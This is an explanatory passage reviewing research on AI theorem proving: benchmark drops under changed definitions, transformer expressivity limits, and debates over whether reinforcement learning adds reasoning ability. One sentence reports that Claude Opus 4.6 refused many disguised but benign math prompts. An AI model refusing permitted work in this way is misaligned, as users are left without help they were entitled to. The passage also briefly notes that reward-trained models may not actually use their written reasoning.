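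*TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models prove theorems when the definitions change. It has 150 exercises from Tao's Lean version of his textbook *Analysis I*, which constructs many standard objects from scratch. Each exercise also has an equivalent statement that uses Mathlib's definitions. Specialised provers' success rates were on average about 26 percentage points lower on Tao's versions than on the Mathlib versions, and general-purpose models' rates were between 13 and 23 points lower.

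| Model | Change | Attempts | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover, 7B | two copies of an inequality combined | 3,200 | 80% | 44% | Zhao and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | rewording, development half of miniF2F | 8 | 78.4% | 71.1% | Olejniczak and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | rewording, test half of miniF2F | 8 | 61.7% | 59.7% | Olejniczak and colleagues |
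| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | Tao's definitions | 128 | 72.7% | 49.3% | Taylor and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Tao's definitions | 8 | 70.0% | 47.3% | Taylor and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1 | Tao's definitions | 8 | 64.7% | 52.0% | Taylor and colleagues |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the provers generalise poorly to unfamiliar definitions. This probably explains part of the result, but Tao's versions may also be harder. A prover using Mathlib's definitions can use thousands of theorems about them. For Tao's definitions, the prompt contained only what Lean needed to compile the statement, so a prover might have to derive basic facts first. A fairer comparison would supply matching lemmas in both versions.

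The strongest models seem less sensitive to how a problem is presented. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised competition problems in 13 reversible ways, such as spelling words backwards or mixing in the text of a second problem, and told the models how to undo the change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost little accuracy, while the average accuracy of open models fell by up to 54%. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the disguised prompts, so its score doesn't measure its mathematical ability. In a separate test, open models became less accurate on a problem after solving several unrelated ones in the same answer, which is a handicap for writing long derivations.

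The models of 2025 and 2026 depend on surface cues much less than BERT did, but most still do to some extent. People do too, since mathematicians work more slowly in unfamiliar notation. None of these studies tested the models that wrote the large proofs of autumn 2026.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Some limits apply however well a model is trained. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens in parallel. One pass can therefore involve a lot of arithmetic, but only a fixed number of operations in sequence, no matter how long the input is.

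Theorists compare a single pass through a transformer to a circuit of fixed depth. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve when some gates can take a majority vote and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place a single pass within TC⁰.

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and we have a long list of shuffles that each rearrange all five. We would normally find the ball by following it through one shuffle at a time. Most complexity theorists believe that no fixed-depth circuit can find it for lists of every length, although nobody has proved this. The task is much easier for a model that writes down the ball's position after each shuffle. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for its next pass, so it only has to work out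 the effect of one shuffle at a time.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyses how writing intermediate steps expands the range of problems a transformer can solve. According to the summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), the gain depends on the number of steps. If this number can grow polynomially with the input, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the number of steps, they can simulate any computer program.

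BERT's logic task is consistent with this. BERT answers in one pass, and the version with weights set by hand needs another layer for each additional step of deduction. Deciding what follows from rules of this kind is one of the hardest problems in P, so unless TC⁰ and P are equal, no single pass can solve it for every problem size.

The same distinction applies to implications between laws. A model that answers "yes" or "no" immediately does a fixed number of sequential operations, whether the shortest derivation has two steps or two thousand. It can still be right very often, because statistical cues predict the answer well on this task. A model that derives the implication writes one new law after another, and each needs only a substitution or a replacement in laws already written, which one pass can easily compute. The difficulty is choosing which substitution to make, and since implication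 between laws is undecidable in general, no step limit that we could compute in advance would be enough for every pair.

These theorems describe what a model can do with some setting of its weights, but BERT's failure shows that training may not find that setting. They also assume that the model uses what it writes. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) warns that rewarding a model only for right answers doesn't ensure this. A proof checker tests the steps of the final proof, but not the informal thinking that came before it.

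### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Reinforcement learning makes models much better at mathematics, but it isn't clear whether they learn to solve new problems or just solve more reliably those they could already sometimes solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their base models using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with many attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one benchmark, with 128 attempts per problem, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version.

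A model that makes many attempts may get the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions. The base model had correctly answered 25 very hard questions from one benchmark at least once, and for 24 of them at least one of its arguments was sound. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly raises the probability of solutions the base model could already find. Training on a stronger model's solutions did add new ones.

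Later experiments have often found the same pattern. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised a model's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes such losses to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. On these problems, training can make the model settle on a more common wrong approach and stop producing the rare correct one.

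Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got a different result from Yue and colleagues. Reinforcement learning gets no training signal from problems on which every attempt fails, so before each round they showed the model a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near or just beyond its limit. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This doesn't really contradict Yue and colleagues, because the new solutions came from a teacher. Cai and colleagues also cite replies more favourable to reinforcement learning, including evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can extend what a model solves.

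Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked at which tokens account for the gains from reinforcement learning, which had raised a small model's pass@1 on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's first choice of token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed only about 4% of tokens and raised the base model's score to 18.4%. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, raised its score to 13.2%.

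So the base model could already write most of a good solution but made a few bad decisions. Making it favour its own most probable solutions more strongly didn't help on these problems, which means the training added some information about which decisions to make. At 256 attempts, the combination of the two models also solved more problems than the trained model alone, 67.5% against 61.4%.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, and training raises the probability of getting each one right from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability of a complete solution rises from about one in a million to 12%. With 256 attempts, the base model would almost certainly fail and the trained model would almost certainly succeed. We could call this a new ability or say that training only made familiar steps more reliable. Both descriptions are correct in a case like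 this, although the title of *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) presents them as alternatives.

For ordinary reinforcement learning on small models, the evidence mostly supports Yue and colleagues. That evidence applies less to theorem provers such as AlphaProof, because a tree search can find proofs that the model would almost never write in a single attempt, and training on those proofs can then extend what the model can prove.

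### What would count as evidence?

Checking a system's proofs of new formal statements is enough to show that the system as a whole can prove theorems. To measure the model's contribution, researchers could keep the search program, the tools and the budget fixed and replace the model's suggestions with random ones, then with those of a hand-written program. The theorems should have no published proofs, so that the model can't recall them from its training data.

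The most useful measure of the model's own steps would be how often they are valid before a checker filters them. If the model follows logical rules, that rate should stay roughly the same when names and definitions change, and when derivations are longer than any in its training data. The model should also detect when a changed assumption makes the conclusion false, which GPT-5.4 often failed to do on BrokenArXiv. Researchers could also alter a step in the model's written reasoning and see whether the later steps change accordingly, or look inside the network for something like the layer-by-layer deduction in the BERT whose weights were set by hand.

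Whether a model reasons does not affect whether a theorem is proved. The kernel checks only the finished proof, so it would accept the same file from a model that reasons, a model that imitates or a program that tries tactics at random.
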